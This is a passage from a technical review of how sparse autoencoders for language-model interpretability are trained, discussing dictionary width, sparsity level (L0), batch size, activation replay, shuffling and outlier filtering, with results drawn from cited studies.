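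Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of those 657 fired on the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary was therefore incomplete, and the researchers kept finding new latents as they stitched to each larger dictionary, up to one with 12,288 latents.

The larger dictionaries have a different problem, which is that their latents can represent combinations of features instead of the individual features. For example, if a model represents three colors and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two active latents, while a dictionary of nine can have a latent for each combination and use only one. The sparsity penalty favors the larger dictionary, although "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

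To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, with only 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 latent directions of a large dictionary. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Many of these parts resembled latents in small ordinary SAEs. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the large dictionary's latents are more than recombinations of simpler ones.

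The paper recommends trying several widths for each task. A developer with unlimited hardware would then have no single width to aim for, and a limited budget would reduce the number of widths tried. The evidence covers only two small models and dictionaries far smaller than the largest that companies have trained.

### Choosing the width by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed a criterion for choosing dictionary width in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). They applied the principle of minimum description length, under which the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down at a given accuracy. Describing an activation means listing its active latents and their strengths. A wider dictionary may make this list shorter, but each entry takes more bits because there are more latents to distinguish.

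Naming one of three colors and one of three shapes takes 1.58 bits each, or 3.17 in total, the same as naming one of nine combinations. The two dictionaries therefore have equal description length, although the nine-latent dictionary looks twice as good by L0 because it uses one active latent instead of two. If the description also includes the dictionary itself, the six-latent dictionary has the shorter description. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, the difference would be much larger, at 200 latents versus 10,000.

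On images of handwritten digits, the group found that latents for line segments gave the shortest descriptions. Latents for whole memorized digits and for tiny fragments both gave longer ones, so the best width for this task was between the extremes.

For language models, the dictionary size that gives the shorter total description depends on how much text the researcher wants to explain. Under Gao and colleagues' joint law for GPT-4, an SAE reaches an error of 0.34 with either 131,072 latents, 128 of them active, or about 2.4 million latents, 32 of them active. If all selections are equally likely, naming the active latents takes about 1,460 bits per token with the smaller dictionary and 560 with the larger. But the larger dictionary has 2.3 million more directions to describe, which adds about 150 billion bits if each direction is stored as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits. The savings per token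 make up for those extra bits only after about 165 million tokens.

Comparing description lengths requires trained SAEs, so a developer whose hardware can handle at most 131,072 latents can choose the best width up to that limit but can only extrapolate beyond it.

### Where the best width lies relative to the hardware

Larger dictionaries generally do better on reconstruction, automated explanations and Gao and colleagues' measures, and on unlearning in the two largest models tested. Even so, memory didn't prevent the academic experiments from using larger dictionaries. By the earlier formula, training 65,536 latents takes about 5 GiB for Gemma 2 2B in SAEBench and 4 GiB for Llama in the unlearning study, which ran on an 80 GB GPU. That study trained SAEs for 88 layers at five widths in 100 hours of computing, so it could presumably have trained wider SAEs by covering fewer layers.

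Sparse probing scores give no reason to prefer any width, and they were also flat in Goodfire's low-precision experiments. Larger dictionaries usually do worse on absorption, concept removal and sensitivity. In most SAEBench designs, the narrowest dictionaries did best on absorption and concept removal, and a dictionary with 4,096 latents needs only about a third of a GiB. Forgetting in GPT-2 Small was also most selective at 4K. These best sizes are far below any hardware limit, but they are at the edge of the tested range, and hedging is a reason not to go much smaller.

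*Med-SegLens* found that an expansion factor of 16 worked better than the smaller and larger factors it tested, partly because many latents died at 32. Better training kept more latents alive in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, so a different training method might raise the best width for medical images on the same hardware.

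## Sparsity level: experiments with known features and with language models

Most public SAEs let fewer than 100 latents fire on each token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that this is usually too few, and that an SAE whose L0 is too low blends the model's features. Their clearest evidence comes from artificial data, where they know the features in advance.

### Fifty known features

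The researchers generated activations of 100 numbers each from 50 features at right angles to one another. The most common feature had a base rate of about 35% and the rarest 5%, and random correlations made some features occur together more or less often than chance. On average, 11 features were active at once, which the researchers call the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs at three sparsity levels.

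| L0 of the SAE | What the latents learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes several features; latents for common features suffer most |
| 11 | Each latent matches one feature |
| 18 | Many latents are correct, but others mix features |

Training the SAE at L0 = 5 produces wrong latents because training minimizes mean squared error, and the wrong latents have a lower error than the correct ones. A correct dictionary, built by hand and limited to the same five active latents per sample, had an error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE.

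This can happen even when the L0 is only slightly off. An earlier forum post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, used 20 features with a true L0 of about 5. An SAE trained at L0 = 4 had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the correct dictionary limited to four active latents.

Starting training with L0 too low also causes errors that persist after L0 is raised. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started at L0 = 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE still found the right features, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

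### Why mixing lowers the error

The paper works through a case with two features and one active latent, which fits the French recipes from the first toy example. Suppose 40% of tokens are from French recipes, 40% are from other French text, and 20% are from text that is neither French nor a recipe. The French feature is (1, 0), the recipe feature is (0, 1), and a French recipe is their sum, (1, 1).

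The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. It rebuilds ordinary French text perfectly, but on a French recipe it can use only one latent, so it loses the other feature and has a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

If the French latent is turned partway toward recipes, to the direction (0.83, 0.55), it fires with a strength of 0.83 on ordinary French text and rebuilds (0.69, 0.46), with an error of 0.31. On a French recipe it fires with a strength of 1.39 and rebuilds (1.15, 0.77), with an error of 0.08. The average error falls to 0.15, although the latent now represents neither French nor recipes.

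An even better solution keeps the French latent representing only French and points the other latent halfway between the French and recipe features. That second latent fires on French recipes and reconstructs them with zero error. The dictionary then has a latent for French recipes but none for recipes in general.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that mixing minimizes the error in this two-latent setting whenever the features occur together. A second theorem extends the argument to any number of features. It considers tilting latent $i$ slightly toward feature $j$, by adding $\varepsilon$ times that feature's direction and rescaling the result to length 1. The error then changes at the rate

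$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A],$$

where $A$ is the event that latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present but its own latent is left out, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. The rate is negative whenever $A$ can happen. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the French example, the error on recipes falls from 1 to 0.80, while the error on other French text rises from 0 to only 0.01. A small tilt always pays, so training would leave the correct dictionary even if it started there.

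The theorem doesn't fully match the experiments. It predicts mixing even between uncorrelated features, as long as they sometimes occur together. But in a smaller test with five features, the researchers found no mixing when the features were uncorrelated. Positive correlations made latents take on some of the related feature, and negative correlations made them take on its opposite. The results probably differ because the theorem leaves out the decoder bias. A bias can supply the average amount of an omitted feature, which leaves only the correlated part for other latents to pick up.

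Negative correlations are very common in language. For example, a text about French poetry is unlikely to mention Harry Potter. If an SAE's L0 is too low, its latent for French poetry might therefore include some "opposite of Harry Potter", which probably doesn't correspond to any concept.

### What sparsity–reconstruction plots reward

Developers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and favoring the design with the lowest error at a given L0. In the 50-feature experiment, the correct dictionary would have ranked below the trained SAE on this plot wherever L0 was under 11. A researcher relying on the plot at those L0 values would therefore reject a training method that recovered the correct dictionary.

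Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) obtained a similar result on a larger scale in *SynthSAEBench*. They generated data from 16,384 features, including related and hierarchical ones, and trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents. One type, Matching Pursuit, picks its latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over. It reconstructed the data best, but its latents matched the true features poorly. The latents of Matryoshka SAEs matched them best, despite poor reconstruction.

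On real activations, nobody can check latents against the true features, but redundancy among the latents can hint at how well they match. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that TopK explained 76% of the variance at an L0 of about 32, more than the paper's alternative design. But the TopK dictionary also contained latents that pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities up to about 0.99. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), recommends reporting reconstruction, sparsity, the ability to distinguish meanings and the effect on the model's predictions as separate results.

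The plots are still standard. He, Wang and colleagues used them in 2026 to evaluate their Qwen3 SAEs, although they also plotted how well the model predicts text from the reconstruction.

Error keeps falling as L0 rises in these plots, so by themselves they give developers no reason to choose a low L0. But they make a low L0 look like an acceptable compromise whose only drawback is slightly worse reconstruction. The toy experiments suggest that the latents are also worse when L0 is low.

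### The search for the right L0 in language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, each on 500 million tokens, and varied L0. They scored the SAEs on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. In both models, scores peaked at an L0 of around 200.

Since probing needs labeled examples, they also wanted a measure that uses only the dictionary. If a common feature leaks into many latents, those latents become more similar to one another. The proposed measure is the average similarity over all pairs of latents:

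$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|,$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. If two pure latents are at right angles, their similarity is 0. If each also takes on a component of 0.3 of some third feature, it becomes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

In Llama, the measure had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range of higher values, which included its lowest point. The researchers therefore look for the "elbow", the point just before the sharp rise. The elbow was near an L0 of 200 in both models, where probing scores were also best.

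They acknowledge that $c_{\text{dec}}$ can rule out an L0 that is much too low but can't identify an exact optimum, that it predicts probing scores less well at high L0, and that it requires training a series of SAEs. They tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimize the measure, which worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. Another limitation is that the proof behind the measure assumes the true features are at right angles. If a model represents related concepts in similar directions, a correct dictionary will have some similar latents too.

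The evidence that a low L0 does harm is stronger than the evidence that 200 is the right value. Probing tests concepts that people chose in advance, and the differences are modest. In a further comparison on layer 12 of Gemma, scores ranged from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

That comparison also suggests that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. The researchers measured how strongly activations point along each latent's direction. Correct latents should mostly give values near zero, because most features are absent from most tokens. At an L0 of 750, most values were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group of very large values appeared. They suspect that some latents became purer while others began to mix features. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

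For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimated that the right L0 is 200 to 250. They looked up the SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and found that most of those with a recorded L0 were below 100. The survey was quick and covered other models and dictionary sizes, for which the best value may differ. Still, Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen3-Instruct SAE all have an L0 below 200.

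### Ninety SAEs, interpretability and steering

Low L0 values may have advantages that probing does not detect. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, covering every combination of three language models, five designs and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. They measured interpretability with automated explanation scores, which declined gradually as L0 rose.

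They also tested steering, which adds a latent's direction to the residual stream to make the model write about the corresponding concept. Another language model rated whether the text contained the concept, stayed relevant to the instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2, and is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0.

Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The coefficient was 0.30 over all 90 SAEs, so in about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering. The agreement depended on L0.

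| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between interpretability and steering | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each of these values comes from only 15 SAEs, and chance alone would often produce values between about −0.37 and 0.37. Only the result for an L0 of 50 is clearly outside that range, and it reflects differences between the three language models as well as between SAE designs.

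Most latents steered poorly, so the researchers selected those that changed the model's next-word prediction most. This roughly doubled the average steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. The agreement between an SAE's interpretability and its improvement was close to zero, at −0.07. However, they measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's original score, which gives an SAE that started with a low score more room to improve, so the result doesn't rule out a link between interpretability and the final steering score.

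A developer who chooses L0 by explanation scores will tend to pick a low value, and this study gives only weak reason to expect that choice to improve steering. The coefficients in the table compare SAEs with the same L0, so they don't show whether a low L0 harms steering, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect.

### Does a real model have a correct L0?

Even in artificial data, the correct L0 is not enough to find the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. Each SAE had the right number of latents and the right L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the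 variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso succeeded with BatchTopK on a much easier problem, with half as many features as dimensions.

In *SynthSAEBench*, the data had a true L0 of 34, and no SAE design came close to perfect at any L0 between 15 and 45. With a higher L0, latents missed fewer cases of their feature but raised more false alarms. The best SAE's F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the labeled features averaged 0.97. If this trade-off also holds in language models, the best L0 depends on the task. Someone searching for every sign of deception would want a higher L0 than someone who needs each detection to be reliable.

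Other researchers reject using the same number of active latents for every token. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates how complex each text is and allows more active latents for complex ones. Gao and colleagues consider their own fixed count per token "likely suboptimal" and would rather fix the average. Letting the count vary by token is compatible with there being a correct average L0.

Methods that choose L0 automatically can produce much higher values. One of them, AFA, assumes features are nearly at right angles and adds latents until their combined length is close to that of the activation. In a comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026), a version of AFA settled at 1,184 active latents, while the researchers had set most of the other designs to about 380. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also note that AFA produces L0 values far above what most people consider practical.

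A more basic objection is that the number of active features may depend on how one describes the model. The blue square counts as one feature or two, depending on the dictionary, and a point on a curved feature may need one latent or several. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso restrict their claim to features that are single directions, for which the count is well defined.

A commenter on the forum post raised the case of a model with almost infinitely many features. The reply was that L0 counts only the features active at once, which is hopefully a small number even if the total is infinite. That answers the objection about the total, but not the one about combinations and curves. For a real model, it is safer to treat the L0 as right for a particular dictionary and purpose than as a property of the model.

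### Whether hardware explains the low values

Hardware could favor a low L0 in at least three ways. The first is that decoding during training takes fewer operations, but with 32,768 latents, reducing L0 from 200 to 50 cuts the operation count by at most about 2%.

A low L0 may require more training. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), which applies SAEs to a weather forecasting model, reports that sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never did. A developer with little computing time would therefore have a reason to avoid very low values.

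Storage is a somewhat better reason for a low L0. The weather researchers considerably reduced the space they needed by storing only the $k$ active latents for each of the model's internal vectors, but they give this as an advantage of fixing the number of active latents, not as a reason to make it small. If each active latent takes eight bytes, four for its number and four for its strength, 500 million tokens take 200 GB at an L0 of 50 and 800 GB at 200. The original activations of Gemma 2 2B would take 4.6 TB, so a group that could store those could also store the latents at an L0 of 200.

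Displaying latents on a website adds little to this. If the site shows a fixed number of example passages for each latent, the space it needs depends on the dictionary size, not on L0.

The most plausible technical reason to keep L0 low is that it reduces the computation needed for circuit graphs and keeps them readable. These graphs show how active latents in one layer influence those in later layers. For a prompt of 20 tokens and one SAE at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, raising L0 from 50 to 200 increases the number of active latents from 26,000 to 104,000 and the number of possible connections sixteenfold. But none of the groups behind the seven large releases gives this reason, and many people use SAEs to examine one layer at a time.

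The best-equipped developers don't use the highest L0 values in their releases. We would expect them to if hardware limits kept L0 low. Google DeepMind included some SAEs with an L0 above 400 in Gemma Scope, but it went no higher than 150 in Gemma Scope 2, and the Qwen team stopped at 100. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with an L0 of up to 820 on two GPUs. Training all 30 of their SAEs on Gemma 2 2B took 17 hours, so a small group can try several values, at least for a small model and a narrow dictionary.

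Readability explains the low L0 values better than hardware limits do. Someone trying to understand a token has to read four times as many latents at an L0 of 200 as at 50, however fast the computer is. Low values also do better on explanation scores and on the token patterns that Gao and colleagues used to describe latents. Developers who rely on these measures would choose a low L0 even with unlimited hardware. Habit probably also plays a part, since the usual range of 20 to 200 gives newcomers little reason to try higher values.

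Limited compute may still affect which tests developers use to choose L0. Wang and colleagues took 15 hours to test steering with one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about half an hour to train it. Few groups could repeat that test for many values of L0. But sparse probing took only two minutes per SAE after a one-time setup, and calculating $c_{\text{dec}}$ for 32,768 latents takes little more arithmetic than a single training step. Developers therefore don't need expensive hardware to check whether L0 is much too low.

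Hardware probably affects the choice of L0 mainly by limiting dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features active at once. A developer whose hardware allows only a narrow dictionary should thus use a lower L0 to get the purest latents. But according to the scaling laws for reconstruction, a narrower dictionary needs more active latents to reach a given error. Raising L0 to compensate for a narrow dictionary may therefore improve reconstruction but make the latents harder to interpret.

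## Batch size, training tokens and stored activations

Besides choosing the dictionary size and L0, a developer has to decide how to feed activations to the SAE. Descriptions of training often conflate four things. Batch size is the number of activations in one training step. The number of training tokens counts every activation the SAE sees, including repeats. The number of unique activations counts each one once and determines how much disk space they need. The quality of the shuffling determines how many different texts contribute to a batch. In one run by Koriagin and colleagues, the batch size was 4,096 and the SAE saw 1.28 billion activations in 312,500 steps. The buffer held only 20 million different activations, so the SAE saw each one 64 times.

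### Batch sizes in use

Published batch sizes range from 1,024, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used for their synthetic benchmark, to 131,072, which Gao and colleagues used. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the usual 4,096, and He and colleagues used 20,480.

Anthropic's researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they used a batch size of 32,768, which they believe is below the critical batch size. Below the critical size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps needed, so a larger batch saves time without wasting data. Above it, the extra activations in each step add little.

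Memory sometimes sets the batch size. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compares several SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. One of them, SpADE, needs more memory than the others, so the researchers halved its batch size to 64 sequences and kept its other settings the same. With the same number of steps, SpADE would see half as much data, which could affect its scores. The researchers also tried doubling the number of steps to compensate.

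Developers can often avoid this problem with gradient accumulation, which processes a batch in pieces and adds up their gradients before changing the weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used it to combine two groups of four sequences. Memory then limits the size of each piece but not the size of the full batch.

Gao and colleagues ran what seems to be the only controlled sweep of batch size in SAE training. On GPT-2 small, SAEs trained with different batch sizes converged to the same reconstruction error, provided the other training settings suited the batch size. With limited compute, however, batch size substantially affected the error reached. Training on 500 million tokens allows about 244,000 weight updates with batches of 2,048 tokens, but only about 3,800 with batches of 131,072. Batch size may therefore affect the results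 when developers stop training before convergence, as many do.

No published sweep appears to measure how batch size affects interpretive quality. Equal reconstruction error across batch sizes wouldn't show that interpretive quality is also equal, since dictionaries with similar errors can have quite different latents.

### Learning rate and dead latents

The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, complicates comparisons between batch sizes. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training still converges falls with the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary 64 times as wide has a maximum rate one eighth as high. Lieberum and colleagues used one learning rate for all the widths in Gemma Scope, which span a 64-fold range. If the same rule holds for their SAEs, a rate low enough for the widest dictionaries was probably lower than necessary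 for the narrowest.

Large batches also make the gradients of rare latents very small. Programs usually average gradients over the batch, so if a latent fires on one token, its gradient is 32 times smaller in a batch of 131,072 than in one of 4,096. Adam normally corrects for this by dividing each gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant, epsilon, but the correction fails when gradients are small compared with epsilon. Gao and colleagues therefore set epsilon to $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$ in many experiments, 16 times smaller than the $10^{-8}$ in Gemma Scope. A developer who copied their batch size but not their epsilon might train rare latents too slowly.

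A latent is usually called dead when it hasn't fired for a set number of tokens, so the equivalent number of training steps depends on the batch size. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens, which is 76 steps at their batch size but 2,441 steps at a batch size of 4,096. Batch size also affects resampling, which restarts dead latents in new directions. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each dead latent restarts from the activation in the current batch that the SAE reconstructs worst, so with a smaller batch there are fewer activations to choose from.

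Differences between models may matter more than any of these settings. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical SAEs on many models and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They explain that when the average activation is large compared with the variation between tokens, a latent that points away from the average can't fire on any input. They predict that a share $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$ of latents in a ReLU SAE will be dead before training starts. Here $\gamma$ is the ratio of the average's length to the variation between tokens, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 4.26 corresponds to a check on 100,000 inputs. The share is practically zero at $\gamma$ = 1 and about 39% at $\gamma$ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3.

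Subtracting the average activation before training removed this cause of dead latents in every model they tested. On the protein model ESM3, an SAE trained this way found more biological concepts than an ordinary one with four times as many latents. Language models benefit less, because Simon and colleagues could already train SAEs without dead latents on all the ones they tested.

### BatchTopK makes the batch part of the method

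In BatchTopK, unlike TopK and JumpReLU, which latents fire on a token depends partly on the other activations in the batch. The French recipe from the toy example had a strength of 3 for French and 2 for recipes. Suppose it shares a batch of two with a token that has a single latent at 1.5, and the average L0 is 1. BatchTopK keeps the two largest values, 3 and 2, so the French recipe token keeps both latents and the other token keeps none. If the other token's latent has a strength of 2.5 instead, BatchTopK keeps 3 and 2.5, and the recipe latent no longer fires, although the French recipe token hasn't changed.

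In a large, well-shuffled batch, the cutoff between kept and discarded values hardly varies. If tokens are independent, its random variation shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so it is nearly six times smaller at 131,072 tokens than at 4,096. But tokens from the same text are not independent. A batch drawn from a few long texts may contain mostly code or mostly poetry, which will shift its cutoff. Gradient accumulation also makes the cutoff vary more if the program selects latents separately within each piece of the batch.

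Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, set the fixed threshold used after training to a running average of the cutoff over batches. If the cutoff varied a lot during training, the fixed threshold will let through more latents than the SAE used in training on some kinds of text, and fewer on others. A hardware limit on batch size could therefore affect the latents of a BatchTopK SAE in a way that it would not affect those of a TopK SAE.

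### How many different activations an SAE needs

Reusing a small buffer of activations would save most of the disk space training requires, and the idea is not new. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) trained on 5 to 50 million activations for one to three passes. Gao and colleagues trained their comparison SAEs for six to eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens.

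In the November 2026 version of their study, Koriagin and colleagues measured how much developers can reuse stored activations. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32 active latents on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, using four widths and three total token budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion). For each combination, they tried eight buffer sizes, from one large enough that the SAE saw each activation only once to one so small that it saw each 128 times. They kept the number of training steps the same within each comparison, so only the variety of the data changed.

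Explained variance (EV) rose quickly with buffer size at first, then leveled off. The table shows the smallest buffer that came within 0.005 of the best EV at a budget of 1.28 billion tokens.

| Latents | Best EV | Smallest sufficient buffer | Disk space | Passes over the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.653 | 20 million | 153 GiB | 64 |
| 32K | 0.681 | 40 million | 305 GiB | 32 |
| 64K | 0.703 | 80 million | 610 GiB | 16 |
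| 128K | 0.720 | 160 million | 1.19 TiB | 8 |

Storing 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 TiB. Reusing a smaller buffer for 8 to 64 passes reduces storage by the same factor. This reduction depends on the training budget, because a longer run can reuse the same buffer more often. Each buffer holds about 1,200 unique activations per latent. With 32 active latents per token, the average latent fires about 39,000 times in one pass at any of the four widths.

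To describe the results with a formula, Koriagin and colleagues convert $U$ unique activations and $T$ training tokens into an effective number of fresh activations:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R = \frac{T}{U} - 1 .$$

$R$ is the number of repeats, and $R^*$ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. A few repeats are almost as good as new data, but however long training lasts, $N_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $U(1 + R^*)$. The fitted $R^*$ falls as dictionaries grow, from about 24 at 16K latents to 8 at 128K. By the formula, 64 passes over 20 million activations are equivalent to 465 million new ones at 16K, but only about 180 million at 128K.

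A second formula predicts EV from the width and this effective number:

$$\text{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,M^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}$$

The published constants fit the measured values if $M$ is in thousands and $N_{\text{eff}}$ in millions. For a developer who can store only 20 million activations, the formula predicts an EV of 0.65 with 16K latents and 0.69 with 128K at the largest budget. The wider dictionary is further from its own best result but still reconstructs better, so limited disk space gives little reason to choose a narrow dictionary. This advantage disappears with very small buffers. With one million activations and the smallest budget, the measured EV was 0.580 at 16K, 0.587 at 32K and 0.586 at 64K.

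The leveling-off also appeared in early and late layers, three Qwen3 models, and TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. With 32K latents and 640 million tokens, Python code and web text each needed 40 million stored activations, and mathematical text needed 80 million. The exact savings are less certain because each result comes from a single training run and the formula's typical error of 0.0048 is nearly as large as the tolerance of 0.005. At 640 million tokens, halving the tolerance doubled the necessary buffer at three of the four widths.

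Replay also saves computation because the language model generates each activation only once. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running time. Based on the earlier operation counts, their smallest sufficient buffers would reduce total computation to about a ninth for 16K latents and about half for 128K, assuming dense multiplication and a forward pass that stops at layer 15.

These results suggest that some past storage limits were avoidable. Llama Scope generated fresh activations for every SAE. If the rule holds for its 32K dictionaries, 305 GiB of stored activations per site would have been enough to train several variants on the same set.

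### Rare features and the limits of replay

Replay can't supply a feature that never entered the buffer. If a feature occurs on a share $p$ of tokens and tokens are independent, the chance that it is missing from $U$ activations is $(1-p)^U$, or roughly $e^{-pU}$.

| Feature occurs once in | Missing from 20 million | Missing from 160 million | Missing from 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
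| 10 million tokens | 14% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 100 million tokens | 82% | 20% | Under 0.001% |
| 1 billion tokens | 98% | 85% | 28% |

Tokens in real text are not independent, which makes a rare feature more likely to be missing from a buffer. If a feature occurs on average once in 10 million tokens, but in clusters of 20 within a single document, a buffer of 20 million tokens contains an average of 0.1 such documents. The chance that the feature is missing is then about 90%, compared with 14% if its occurrences were independent.

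A feature that occurs in the buffer may still not get a latent. If it occurs twice in 20 million activations, it appears 128 times over 64 passes, always in the same two contexts. The same number of fresh activations would provide about 128 different contexts, making it easier to learn what those contexts have in common.

EV can hardly detect such a loss, because a feature on one token in 10 million typically accounts for a share of the variance far below the tolerance of 0.005. But a dictionary of 16K latents would probably leave out such rare features even with unlimited data, because it has to cover thousands of more common ones first. The risk is greater for a very wide dictionary, which a developer might train to find rare concepts.

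Koriagin and colleagues ran some of the *SAEBench* tests on 24 SAEs trained for 640 million tokens. Sparse probing results hardly changed with buffer size. Automated explanation scores stayed high throughout but came close to their best only with buffers two to four times the size needed for EV. Absorption did not improve steadily with more unique data, and it got worse in SAEs with 32K and 64K latents. None of these tests is designed to detect rare features.

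Ghosh and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on less data learn the same latents by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to that of the 500-million SAEs early in training, and absorption was often better with less data. They paired each latent with its closest counterpart and counted a match if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents matched at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. So two SAEs can reconstruct almost equally well with mostly different latents.

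Factors other than lack of variety may also contribute. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once. With their batch size of 2,048, however, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000. The smaller runs may therefore have had much less training as well as less data. Koriagin and colleagues' design separates these two effects. SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points also disagree on many latents.

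The choice of activations also affects the results. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that picks activations far from those already chosen. The second method tended to pick activations with larger norms (lengths), 29% larger on average for the 5-million sample from Gemma 2 2B. It gave higher automated explanation scores in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction.

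### Shuffling and context length

Neighboring tokens share a topic and a style, so a batch of consecutive tokens is less varied than its size suggests. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations for Gemma Scope in groups of about a million. If each text has about 1,000 tokens, a group covers about 1,000 texts, and a batch of 4,096 tokens includes roughly four from each. Without shuffling, the batch would come from about four texts.

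Hardware probably explains why they stopped there. A million activations from Gemma 2 9B take about 14 GB, which fits in a computer's memory, while shuffling 8 billion means rearranging over 100 TiB on disk. The developers speculate that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but write that this "was not systematically checked". The only other evidence is weak: *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* ranks shuffling last of five techniques, commenting "not important?", but its results come from a one-layer model and use L0 and loss recovered, which don't measure interpretability.

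Large batches and short passages reduce the need for shuffling. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, so even an unshuffled batch of 131,072 activations would draw on 2,048 passages. The study of language-specific concepts used eight sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. If the program keeps these sequences whole, a batch of 16,384 activations comes from only eight passages.

Gao and colleagues give no reason for choosing 64-token passages. Other projects have used 128 tokens, the *Training SAEs* tutorial uses 256, and Ghosh and colleagues used 1,024 or 2,048. Short passages also have drawbacks. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct and suggest that the model represents more features there. An SAE trained on 64-token passages gets no activations from the middle of a long document, so it may miss features that depend on distant text. Its reconstruction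 scores will also be better on short passages than on long ones. Nobody seems to have tested how passage length affects the latents, although a developer could do so with the dictionary size and number of tokens fixed.

### Removing very large activations

Language models often produce enormous activations at the first token of a text, and some developers discard them, citing stability. The *Qwen-Scope* team removed activations with extremely large norms to stabilize the reconstruction objective but gave no cutoff. Ghosh and colleagues removed those above ten times a reference norm. Unlike partial shuffling, this choice has little to do with hardware.

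Filtering can greatly change the scores. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction carried 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. If one direction carries 99% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30% of the rest has an FVU of only 0.3%. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

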